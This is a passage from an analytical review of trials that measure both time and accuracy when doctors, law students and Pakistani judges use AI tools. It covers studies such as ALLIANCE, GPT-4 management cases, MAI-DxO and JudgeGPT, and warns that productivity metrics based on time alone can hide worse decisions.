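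AI support can also free attention for the hard part of a decision. When Rosbach and colleagues' experts worked alone, time pressure made their estimates worse, and AI support reduced that harm. In groups, a tool can help without recommending anything. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three had to choose the best job candidate in a *hidden-profile task*, in which each member has different information and the group can identify the best choice only by pooling it. With an AI facilitator, the share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%. The facilitator knew neither the candidates' ratings nor the right answer, so it can't have improved the result by steering groups towards that answer.

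People may not use the freed attention for the hard part. Workers in the Bank of Korea survey apparently took most of their saved time as leisure. Evaluators could use document logs to get a rough idea of whether a caseworker who saved time on searching spent any of it on testimony that is hard to assess. Written answers would also help. Sivaraman and colleagues recommend that evaluators ask clinicians to write a diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient, instead of recording only whether they accepted the AI's. People often accept part of a suggestion and reject the rest, which a yes-or-no record would miss.

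## What do clinical trials show when time and accuracy are both measured?

In several randomised trials, researchers have timed doctors and marked their written answers. Most of these trials use *vignettes*, written descriptions of patients for whom experts already know the diagnosis or have agreed what a good answer contains. This gives researchers a standard to mark against, which asylum decisions lack. Results were mixed on whether AI makes doctors faster, and the largest time saving came with no measurable gain in accuracy.

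### Twice as fast and wrong as often

That saving comes from ALLIANCE, a trial of Prof. Valmed, a medical chatbot that European regulators have cleared for sale. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Johannes Knitza and colleagues recruited 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, and gave them three published cases. One was a 61-year-old man with Cogan syndrome, a rare disease, who had ringing in his ears, worsening hearing, joint pain and red eyes. Half the physicians, chosen at random, could use Prof. Valmed. According to the registry entry on Syfrah, the others could use anything except large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

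Physicians with the tool averaged 94 seconds per case, 54% less than the 206 seconds averaged by those without it. Physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases with the tool and 35.0% without it. They could also list alternatives, and the correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 49.2% of cases with the tool and 39.2% without it. Both differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

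The trial was too small to show that the tool saved almost two minutes without reducing accuracy. Each group made roughly 120 diagnoses. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in first-choice accuracy runs from about 14 percentage points worse with the tool to 10 points better. At the measured drop of 1.7 points, the break-even value λ* is about 110 minutes per extra wrong diagnosis. At a drop of 14 points, it would be about 13 minutes, and treating someone for the wrong disease can easily waste more time than that.

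The physicians also stated how confident they were. Before consulting the tool, those in the AI group were 39% confident on average and right 22% of the time. With it, they were 57% confident and right 33% of the time. They were overconfident to begin with and became more so, since their confidence rose by 18 points and their accuracy by only 11. A doctor who is more confident in a wrong diagnosis has less reason to order the test that would correct it.

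On its own, Prof. Valmed put the right disease first in 33.3% of cases, matching the average for physicians who used it. Knitza and colleagues found signs of substantial over-reliance, although the matching averages don't prove that physicians copied the tool's answers. More than 80% of users said they would use it again, while only 36% said it was easy to fix mistakes when using it.

### Slower and more accurate

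Knitza also worked on an earlier rheumatology trial with nearly the opposite result. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) gave three vignettes to 68 medical students in Marburg. According to the registry entry, *AI to improve the diagnosis of rare rheumatic diseases*, one group had ChatGPT with a standard opening prompt, and the researchers encouraged the other to use resources such as search engines. The students with ChatGPT put the right disease first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others, but they took 76% longer per case (505 seconds instead of 287).

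Without AI, the students did about as well as the ALLIANCE physicians, so the quality of the tool probably explains much of the contrast. ChatGPT alone got 71.6% of the students' cases right, more than twice Prof. Valmed's score in ALLIANCE, though the cases may have differed in difficulty. With ChatGPT, the students spent 3.6 more minutes per case and made 45 fewer errors per 100 cases, so using it was worthwhile if avoiding a wrong diagnosis justified more than about eight extra minutes.

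Deciding how to manage a patient's care is closer to the judgment tasks of a court or an asylum office than diagnosis is, because it more often lacks a single right answer. A doctor who finds a 2 cm nodule in a patient's lung might order a biopsy today if the patient is unlikely to come back, or book one for later if the hospital can reliably follow up. Goh and colleagues, in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested 92 physicians on five cases that involved such decisions. All the physicians could use ordinary references, and half also had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the trial began in November 2023.

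The physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those without it scored 35.7%. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the gain was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The physicians with GPT-4 also took longer, averaging 802 seconds per case instead of 690, a difference of 119 seconds after the same adjustment (17 to 221). Each physician had an hour, and the group with GPT-4 completed 178 cases while the other group completed 197, so output measured in cases per hour was about 10% lower with GPT-4.

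Slowing down explains little of the gain from using GPT-4. Goh and colleagues found that each extra minute on a case went with a score only 0.6 points higher, so two extra minutes would account for little more than one point. Answer length explains more of the gain, since longer answers scored higher and adjusting for length reduced it to 3.7 points. The graders awarded points for good suggestions and deducted none for bad ones, which favours people whose chatbot supplies a long list of ideas. Ratings of potential harm differed little between the groups. Graders judged that 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% of the others could cause severe harm.

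The third trial in which AI slowed doctors down came closer to a real consultation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors each talked to 20 simulated patients voiced by an AI model. In 140 of the 260 consultations, a separate AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. After adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among those submitted 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it, while the average consultation lengthened by 10.7%, from 329 seconds to 364.

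The researchers' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the maker of the assistant. The researchers also barred the unassisted doctors from looking anything up, so the accuracy gain is probably larger than it would be if those doctors had a search engine. The same rule may have exaggerated the slowdown, because people finish sooner when they have nothing to consult.

### Similar times, different accuracy

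An older trial by Goh's group, published in 2024, found little difference in either time or accuracy. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six vignettes. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and took 519 seconds per case, compared with 74% and 565 seconds for those with conventional resources. Neither the difference in score nor the 8% time saving was statistically significant. The physicians gained little from GPT-4 even though it scored 16 points higher on its own than the physicians working without it.

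That result is now mainly of historical interest because both the models and the ways of using them have changed. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial in which 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, received up to ten difficult cases. The group with suggestions from GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in 57.5% of answers, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. Completion times did not differ significantly.

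In the AI group, participants answered each case alone before they saw the suggestions, and 25.4% of these first answers included the right diagnosis. A before-and-after comparison would put the gain at 32 points, whereas the difference between the two groups was 20 points. People who know they will get a second try may put less work into the first, so using first answers as the baseline can overstate how much the tool helped.

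### How a time-only evaluation would rank the tools

The table lists the six trials from the largest time saving to the largest slowdown.

| Trial | Tool | Participants and cases | Seconds per case, without → with | Accuracy or score, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLIANCE | Prof. Valmed | 82 physicians, 3 cases | 206 → 94 | 35.0% → 33.3% |
| Diagnosis, 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 physicians, up to 6 cases | 565 → 519 | 74% → 76% |
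| Kidney disease | GPT-5 | 97 participants, up to 10 cases | No significant difference | 37.2% → 57.5% |
| Primary care | Medsys AI assistant | 13 physicians, 20 cases | 329 → 364 | 62.3% → 74.6% |
| Management | GPT-4 | 92 physicians, up to 5 cases | 690 → 802 | 35.7% → 43.0% |
| Rheumatology students | ChatGPT | 68 students, 3 cases | 287 → 505 | 32.4% → 77.5% |

An office that measured only time would rank Prof. Valmed first and the students' ChatGPT last. If it considered only tools with a reported time saving, it would keep the top two and reject the other four, which were the ones that made people measurably more accurate.

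The accuracy column isn't an exact ranking either, because some trials counted correct diagnoses and others awarded points for reasoning. Six trials are also too few to show that slower tools are generally better. In the primary-care study, longer consultations were not significantly more accurate after the researchers accounted for whether the doctor had AI.

GPT-4 appears in the table twice, second from the top and second from the bottom. Its position depended on the task and on how physicians used it, so a time saving in one trial is weak evidence of what the same software will do elsewhere.

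### When the advice is wrong

In these trials the tools gave their usual advice, right or wrong. To measure the effect of wrong advice, researchers have to introduce it deliberately or analyse the cases where it occurs.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and check its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

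Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first choice was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups looked at the advice, although they didn't have to. The training evidently didn't fully protect them from the flawed advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group.

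The comparison group had correct advice, so the 14-point difference doesn't show that physicians would have done better without AI. An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested 60 physicians with unaltered AI. Bentegeac and colleagues report its result as 71.4% with AI and 42.6% without. A tool that makes some errors might therefore still help physicians overall, but it doesn't help the patients whose cases it gets wrong.

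A simulation with nurses did include people working without AI. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), written by the researchers who ran it, describes how 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases. Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Some saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, some saw the vital signs with AI annotations, and some saw both.

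The researchers measured performance by how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. With the most accurate predictions, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. With the most misleading ones, which included cases that nurses handled easily on their own, they did 96% to 120% worse. A 100% decline means participants were equally concerned about emergencies and stable patients, and a larger decline means they were more concerned about the stable patients. Annotating the predictions to show nurses which data mattered made no significant difference.

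Doctors in the primary-care study may have been almost equally receptive to good and bad suggestions. The assistant generated suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some, so Cusacovich and colleagues could see how often doctors would have given the same diagnosis anyway. When the assistant was right, displaying its suggestion raised the share of doctors who agreed with it from 64% to 82%. When it was wrong, agreement rose from 40% to 57%. The second increase could be due to chance, since the assistant was wrong in only 98 consultations. But if it is real, doctors weren't distinguishing good suggestions from bad ones, and their overall accuracy improved because the assistant was right more often than not.

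The kidney-disease trial looks more reassuring because only one of 69 correct first answers became incorrect after the participant saw a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. But one would expect about 69 correct first answers from the whole AI group, so that number probably includes many cases where GPT-5 was also right. Correct advice couldn't have misled those participants, so the rate among people who saw wrong advice could be much higher than one in 69. Answering first may also have protected participants, as it did for the people judging defendants in Agudo and colleagues' experiment.

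### Why the average hides it

The result from Pakistan can show how an average conceals this kind of failure. Suppose that physicians score $S_r$ when the advice is right and $S_w$ when it is wrong, and that the tool is wrong in a share *p* of cases. Their average score is

$$(1-p)\,S_r + p\,S_w = S_r - p\,(S_r - S_w)$$

In the trial *p* was one half, and the average fell by 14 points. If the flawed advice did all its damage in the three cases that contained it, the loss in those cases was 28 points. (If physicians who noticed an error then distrusted good advice on other cases, the figure is too high.)

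If a better tool is wrong in one case out of 20, the same 28-point loss lowers the average by only 1.4 points. The confidence interval in Qazi and colleagues' trial extended almost 6 points either side of the estimate, so a trial of that size would very probably not detect so small a drop. A hospital would see a high average and a short completion time, but patients whose cases the tool gets wrong would be no safer than before.

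For this reason, the nurses' researchers recommend testing people with strong, mediocre and poor AI advice and considering the results for each separately.

Better information about which advice to doubt can reduce the damage from AI errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians who had AI training and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a percentage and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on the average judgment of three other AI models. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

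A light that turns red on a particular case is more useful than a general warning that AI can err, because it shows the physician where to spend time. It also takes only a moment to read. But the physicians received both kinds of cue together, so the trial can't show which one helped. Researchers had also planted the errors, which may be easier for other models to detect than mistakes that AI systems tend to share. If all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would be green and the physician would have even less reason to check.

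### Newer systems tested without a doctor

Some newer tools are accurate enough to make wrong advice much rarer. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through cases step by step. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient, what to examine and which tests to order. The system revises its working diagnosis as results come in. This is closer to a doctor's job than reading a finished vignette, because part of the difficulty is choosing the right question.

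The researchers used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Park (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), on the Korean news site iNews24, that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of them correctly. General physicians got 22% right without references and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, which are more typical of everyday medicine, the system got 80% right and physicians 47%.

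These scores compare the tool alone with physicians working without it. The study shows that MAI-DxO can outperform general physicians on simulated cases, but not how accurate or fast a physician would be when using it. Park also reports a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals would normally give cases this hard to specialists or a team, not to a generalist. This criticism applies less to the emergency cases.

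Physicians who use an accurate tool don't automatically match its accuracy. GPT-5 alone included the right diagnosis in 77.1% of the kidney-disease cases, almost 20 percentage points more than the participants who saw its suggestions. Participants gave 178 wrong first answers in cases where GPT-5 had the right one, and they corrected only 85 of them. In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. The rheumatology students did slightly better than ChatGPT.

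A system's lead on curated cases may shrink in practice, which would weaken the case for letting a tool decide more by itself if it outperforms doctors who use it. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine. Of the studies that used real-world data, only 19 were randomised trials. The models beat people in 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. The 33% is a poor guide to systems like MAI-DxO, because models improve so quickly that a review of this size is partly out of date when it appears. The effect of realism is harder to dismiss, because better models don't make vignettes more like real patients.

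### From vignettes to patients

Whoever writes a vignette has already decided which facts matter. A real patient may forget to mention a symptom, or mention several that are unrelated to the illness. The simulated consultations and MAI-DxO's step-by-step cases reproduce some of this, but their patients still answer from a script and don't get better or worse after the session.

The trials also used an unusual mix of cases. ALLIANCE used rare diseases, and Cusacovich and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases. The assistant raised accuracy by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of their cases but lowered it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. If a clinic saw nine easy patients for every hard one, these figures would imply an average loss of about 3 points, although the study as a whole found a gain of 12.

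That calculation illustrates the problem but isn't a forecast. A case counted as easy if unassisted doctors usually got it right, and each case had only about three unassisted consultations. A few lucky diagnoses could therefore make a case look easy and the assistant look harmful, while a few unlucky ones could make a case look hard and the assistant look more helpful than it was. Still, an office shouldn't assume that a benefit measured on difficult cases will carry over to ordinary ones, where people need less help.

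A vignette score also doesn't measure how errors affect patients, since a wrong diagnosis may still lead to a useful test and a correct one may lead to a treatment the patient can't tolerate. An hour-long trial can't detect effects that build up over months, such as the possible loss of skill that researchers have studied in doctors who use AI during colonoscopies.

To measure these things, researchers have to follow patients, as they have done in large breast-screening trials. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports on DDX-BRO, a trial in four Swiss emergency departments of 1,204 adults who had come in with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or non-specific symptoms. Each department alternated between periods when doctors used diagnostic software and periods when they worked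 as usual. The researchers looked for signs within 14 days that the diagnosis might have been poor: unscheduled medical care, a changed diagnosis, an unexpected transfer to intensive care, or death.

At least one of these signs occurred in 100 of the 559 patients whose doctors used the software and in 119 of the other 645, which is 18% in both groups. The confidence interval runs from about five fewer such patients per 100 with the software to about four more. The trial began in June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about today's systems. Its outcome measure is also imperfect, because a patient may return when a correctly diagnosed illness gets worse, and a missed cancer may not show up within two weeks.

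Microsoft has partnered with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test MAI-DxO with patients. Park reports that the study has begun, while EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes it as planned. A trial like this needs many more people than a vignette study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 18% to 15% in an outcome like the Swiss one, researchers would need about 2,400 patients in each group, four times as many as in DDX-BRO. ALLIANCE needed only 82 physicians to show that a tool saved almost two minutes per case.

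## What do studies of legal work and judging show?

A legal memo has no equivalent of a confirmed diagnosis, so researchers depend on graders, who can disagree. Several trials have measured both how long law students took and how good their work was. The largest study followed working judges in Pakistan and counted how many cases their courts finished.

### Law students with GPT-4

The first randomised trial dates from the summer of 2023. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 60 students at the University of Minnesota four tasks that junior lawyers often do. Students were randomly assigned to do each task with or without GPT-4, and the graders didn't know who had used it.

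| Task | Change in time with GPT-4 | Change in grade (4.0 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) | −24.1% | +0.17 |
| Contract | −32.1% | +0.24 |
| Section of an employee handbook | −21.1% | +0.07 |
| Client memo | −11.8% | −0.07 |

The time savings were large, but quality changed little. Even the 0.24 gain on the contract is less than the step from a B to a B-plus. The client memo is the closest of the four to a judgment task, because the writer has to decide how the law applies to someone's situation. It had the smallest time saving and the only drop in grade, although the drop is too small to mean much.

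Where GPT-4 improved quality, the weakest students gained most. It saved slow and fast students about the same amount of time, so an employer who looked only at time wouldn't have seen whose work improved most. The students judged the tool's effects fairly accurately. Before learning their grades, they expected it to help more with speed than with quality, and they correctly identified the tasks where it improved quality most.

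Choi and colleagues called their results a lower bound on how much AI could improve lawyers' efficiency because they expected tools and training to get better. Both have improved since, and the trial is now mainly of historical interest.

### Quality per minute

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) tested two newer tools with 127 law students on six tasks. One was Vincent AI, which searches legal sources and bases its answers on what it finds. The other was o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons in steps before answering. A third group worked without AI.

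Vincent AI and o1-preview both significantly improved the quality of the work, whereas GPT-4 had improved it only slightly and unevenly. Students with o1-preview wrote deeper analysis. Vincent AI did not increase the number of *hallucinations*, which are plausible inventions such as a court case that never happened. Schwarcz and colleagues report this only for Vincent AI, so o1-preview may not be the safer tool to cite from.

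They also report that the tools raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of between 50% and 130%. These can't be time savings, since nobody can save 130% of their time. The natural reading is quality points per minute. On that definition, if *q* is the change in quality as a share and τ is the time saved as a share, the productivity gain *g* is

$$g = \frac{1 + q}{1 - \tau} - 1$$

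If quality stays the same, a 50% productivity gain means a time saving of 33%, and a 130% gain means a saving of 57%. If quality also rises by 20%, the same gains mean time savings of only 20% and 48%. Older results also sound better when converted to this measure. The 32.1% of time that GPT-4 saved on contracts would be a 47% productivity gain even if the contracts were no better.

The larger problem is that productivity can rise while quality falls. In this invented example, two tools have the same productivity gain:

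| | Quality (out of 100) | Minutes | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 80 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Tool A | 90 | 75 | 1.2 |
| Tool B | 60 | 50 | 1.2 |

Tools A and B both raise productivity by 50%, even though A improves the memo and B makes it much worse. Productivity here is quality divided by time, so it rises whenever quality falls by a smaller percentage than time does. But a client who needs a memo that scores at least 70 points can't use two that score 60 instead.

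The ratio also depends on where the grading scale starts. If the graders had scored the worst acceptable memo 0 instead of 50, all three scores would be 50 points lower. For the same memos, Tool A would then show a gain of 78% and Tool B a loss of 33%.

The clinical trials show how misleading the measure could be. In ALLIANCE, the rheumatology trial, physicians with the chatbot were 54% faster and got slightly fewer first diagnoses right, which is a 109% gain in correct diagnoses per minute. The students in Marburg more than doubled their accuracy but took longer, so their gain on the same measure would be only 36%. Schwarcz and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting quality separately, and their quality results are the better reason to take the tools seriously.

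### Highlighting and summaries

Some of the clearest evidence of faster work without worse results comes from AI that highlights existing text. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 law students to find particular text in a legal complaint and judge the complaint's quality. Each student saw the complaint with AI-highlighted passages, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither.

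Highlighting cut the time by 30% without lowering quality on any measure. The summary changed neither time nor quality. Students with both aids were faster than those with no help but slower than those with highlighting alone, perhaps because the summary was one more thing to read.

A vendor could sell either highlights or one-sentence summaries as a way to get through documents faster, but only the highlights did that here. This makes sense if most of the work is finding the right passage, because a highlight takes the reader to the original words, while a summary leaves them to search for those words themselves. The labelled transcript that three barristers proposed for asylum caseworkers would work much like the highlights.

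The time saved also depends on what the software highlights. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. One version coloured each word according to how much weight the model had given it when writing the summary. This reduced checking time from 148 seconds per complaint to 83. Another version highlighted words that appeared in both the complaint and the summary, and it saved no time.

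In interviews, the two employees also said that the first kind of highlighting made them trust the summaries more. That trust may be misplaced, since colouring the source text doesn't make a summary more accurate. Highlighting can also draw attention away from an important passage that the software missed. Nielsen and colleagues found no sign of this in their quality measures, but one short task can't rule it out for long files. Two of the four researchers worked at Thomson Reuters Labs, part of a company that sells legal software, though a sales motive is unlikely to explain the null result for summaries.

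### An AI assistant in Pakistan's courts

The strongest evidence that AI can speed up real legal decisions comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) built JudgeGPT, an assistant for the country's trial courts, and tested it in 118 districts with 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges.

JudgeGPT is a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, it searches 129,235 rulings and statutes for the ten best-matching passages, then writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can open to read the source.

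| | Tool and targeted training | Tool and general course | General course only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Access to JudgeGPT | Yes | Yes | No |
| Course | How to use JudgeGPT and check its answers | Technology and law | Technology and law |
| Prompts per judge, compared with no access | +212 | +25 | |

Both courses had six lectures. The targeted course recommended safer uses, such as improving a draft, and warned against asking open-ended legal questions, which are more likely to produce hallucinations. Judges who took it used the tool far more and devoted a larger share of that use to editing and summarising.

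Nearly 60% of prompts were requests for information about law or procedure. About a fifth were requests for the AI to make part of the judgment. In one anonymised example, a judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked what should happen to the case.

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district with a typical share of trained judges resolved 1,848 more cases a year, 6.3% of the average district's total. The count comes from official court statistics, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or on when timing began. It also measures the result a government wants from a faster court, which the asylum pilots did not measure.

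Judges with the tool and targeted training reported spending about as many hours on legal research and administration as the control group, and rated their workload the same. But court records showed that they finished more cases. A survey of hours alone would not have shown this increase, so evaluators should count finished work when they can.

### Where the 6.3% comes from

The 6.3% doesn't come from comparing the three groups in the table. The court statistics give one total per district per year, and the latest edition ends in December 2024. By then, neither the judges with the general course and the tool nor those with the course alone had started. Mehmood and colleagues instead compared districts where many judges had received the tool and targeted training in March 2024 with districts where few had. They estimate that

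$$\text{extra cases per year} = 9{,}239 \times \text{share of judges trained in March 2024}$$

The median share was about 20%, which gives 1,848 extra cases. The average district resolved 29,201 cases a year, but a few very large districts raise that average, and half of the yearly totals were below 11,731. In a district that resolved 11,731 cases, 1,848 more would be a 16% increase, so the percentage depends heavily on the baseline.

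The comparison is also not fully random. According to the researchers' registered design, also titled *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges signed up first. The researchers randomly assigned 487 of them to get the tool in March 2024 and 492 to wait until September. Another 580 judges signed up later, and only they were randomly divided among the three groups. The early volunteers rated their own legal research abilities higher than the later ones did, so comparing all 1,197 trained judges with the control group partly compares different kinds of people.

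The number of volunteers also affects the district comparison. In a district with 20 judges, if ten volunteer and five go first, the share who go first is 25%. If only two volunteer and one goes first, it is 5%. That gap comes from how many judges volunteered, not from the random draw. Districts with many volunteers may have been speeding up for other reasons, such as an energetic chief judge. The analysis adjusts for each district's usual output and its numbers of judges and vacancies, but not for how many judges volunteered. Mehmood and colleagues checked whether the share of trained judges was related to earlier caseloads or court size and found no significant link.

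Other changes in 2024 matter because the year was unusual, with Pakistan's trial courts closing 50% more cases than in 2023, and 82% more criminal cases. The analysis removes the average national change, but if the surge happened to be larger where more judges had volunteered, it can't remove that difference.

The effect is also surprisingly large. With about 20 judges per district, 9,239 extra cases would be 462 per trained judge per year, or almost nine a week, on top of a normal workload of about 27. But judges with targeted training sent only about five prompts a week over their first 40 weeks, which works out to nearly two extra cases per prompt. That is a lot, although one prompt could produce a template for dozens of routine orders, and the course may have taught judges to write faster without the tool.

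The summary statistics also give the share of trained judges an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share can't exceed 1. This may be a harmless mistake in one table, but if those values went into the main analysis, a few districts could have largely determined the result. The researchers left out one region at a time and the effect stayed positive, which is reassuring. When they used the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of the share, the effect was again positive, but with all the controls included it was no longer significant at the 5% level.

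The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists describe experiments in advance, listed case disposal rates as an outcome to evaluate. This makes it less likely that the researchers tried many outcomes and kept the best one. But they added the district comparison later, when the court statistics became available.

The evidence makes it likely that JudgeGPT and the training helped courts finish more cases, but it doesn't support using the 6.3% figure to plan how many judges a country needs. A comparison that accounted for the number of volunteers in each district would be more convincing, and so would the 2025 statistics, which should show whether the gain lasted. The number of people who logged in to JudgeGPT fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of 1,531 with accounts.

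### How the researchers looked for worse decisions

Mehmood and colleagues checked quality in several ways. They first measured appeals, which averaged 19 per 1,000 resolved cases and fell by less than 1% at typical exposure. If judges had rushed, more people might have appealed.

But appeals take time, and a delay can make this ratio fall when decisions get worse. Suppose a district resolves 1,000 cases a year and receives 20 appeals, half of them against the previous year's decisions. It then speeds up and resolves 1,063 cases, each 5% more likely than before to be appealed. That year it receives 10 appeals against old decisions and about 11 against new ones. The rate is 19.9 per 1,000, slightly lower than before, although the new decisions are worse. (These numbers are invented.)

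Counting appeals also leaves out people who can't afford to appeal. An appeal shows only that someone objected, not that the judge was wrong. To assess whether judges were wrong, researchers need to know how many decisions higher courts overturn. Mehmood and colleagues expect to wait several years for meaningful data on this.

The second measure used the text of rulings that judges had submitted as coursework. An AI model, GPT-5-mini, compared rulings that the same judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later ruling higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had the tool and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. The difference, based on 259 judges, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimate for judges who had the tool and the general course was too imprecise to be useful.

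Two Pakistani lawyers each compared 90 pairs of rulings without knowing which came first. They agreed with the AI model 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%), but two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The model may also be biased toward text that AI has polished.

Neither the model nor the lawyers compared the rulings with the evidence in the case, so a clear, well-organised ruling could have scored highly even if it left out an important witness. The researchers also counted how many statutes and precedents each ruling cited and found no significant fall, but they don't report checking whether the citations were real or supported the argument.

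More than half of the judges in the control group said they used generative AI at least once a week, and a detection tool classified 15% of the text in the group's rulings as AI-generated. The comparison therefore shows the effect of JudgeGPT and the training that came with it on judges who could already use other chatbots. If those chatbots were making rulings worse, the comparison would partly hide it.

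In Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), Mehmood explains that it was infeasible for legal experts to evaluate large numbers of judgments. A smaller sample would still have helped, because lawyers who read a few hundred rulings alongside the case files could have found serious omissions that neither appeals nor writing scores would reveal.

### A return of $38.50 per dollar

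Mehmood and colleagues also calculated that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves the court system a net $38.50. They assumed that a trained judge resolves 33% more cases, a figure that follows from the district estimate, so eight judges with the tool can do the work of ten without it. The court system would save two salaries, which come to $24,646 a year, and spend $624 on the tool for eight judges.

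The researchers describe the figure as the salary value of the extra capacity, which would become a saving only if someone changed staffing or budgets. No court cut two posts. The cost covers computing but not the labour of building, maintaining and supporting the tool. The calculation also assigns no cost to any extra errors.

The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* omits most of these qualifications and puts the $38.50 in its headline. The study counted resolved cases and didn't show that backlogs had shrunk. The Decoder also reports that most of the gains disappear without training. That is true of how much judges used the tool, but nobody knows whether it is true of resolved cases, because the court statistics end before the judges in the general course received JudgeGPT.

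### Errors found after filing

Some AI errors are discovered only after a document reaches a court. In July 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, each judge said that a staff member had used an AI tool and that the draft had been issued before the usual review. Judged only by drafting time, both rulings would have looked efficient despite their mistakes.

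Lawyers have made similar mistakes much more often, typically by citing cases that a chatbot invented. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with such errors, and it had hundreds of entries by the end of 2025. The list shows that these errors reach the courts, but it can't show how often, because nobody knows how many documents lawyers wrote with AI and got right.

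Changes in the count are hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose the number of cases on a list doubles in a year. If lawyers used AI for three times as many documents, the share with a reported error fell by a third. If opposing lawyers also started checking citations more carefully, the share that actually contained errors may have fallen even further.

The count also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. Anyone with a legal database can discover that a case doesn't exist. But someone has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the point it is cited for, and it takes a lawyer who knows the subject to see that a brief left out the best argument. A tool that searches real rulings can reduce citations to nonexistent cases without reducing the other two kinds of error.

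To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to choose documents at random and check every citation. They would also have to include documents written without AI, since people miscite cases too. Mehmood and colleagues already have about 4,000 rulings from before and after judges received JudgeGPT. Looking up the citations in those rulings would show how much the rate of invented cases changed, but would not measure errors of judgment.

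## What do studies of analysis and military planning show?

Business analysts and military planners often have to make recommendations before they have all the facts. One large trial gave management consultants a problem with a known right answer, so the researchers could measure errors as well as time. The US Air Force has reported far larger speedups than any of the medical or legal trials, but it has reported much less about the quality of the resulting plans.

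### A business problem that GPT-4 got wrong

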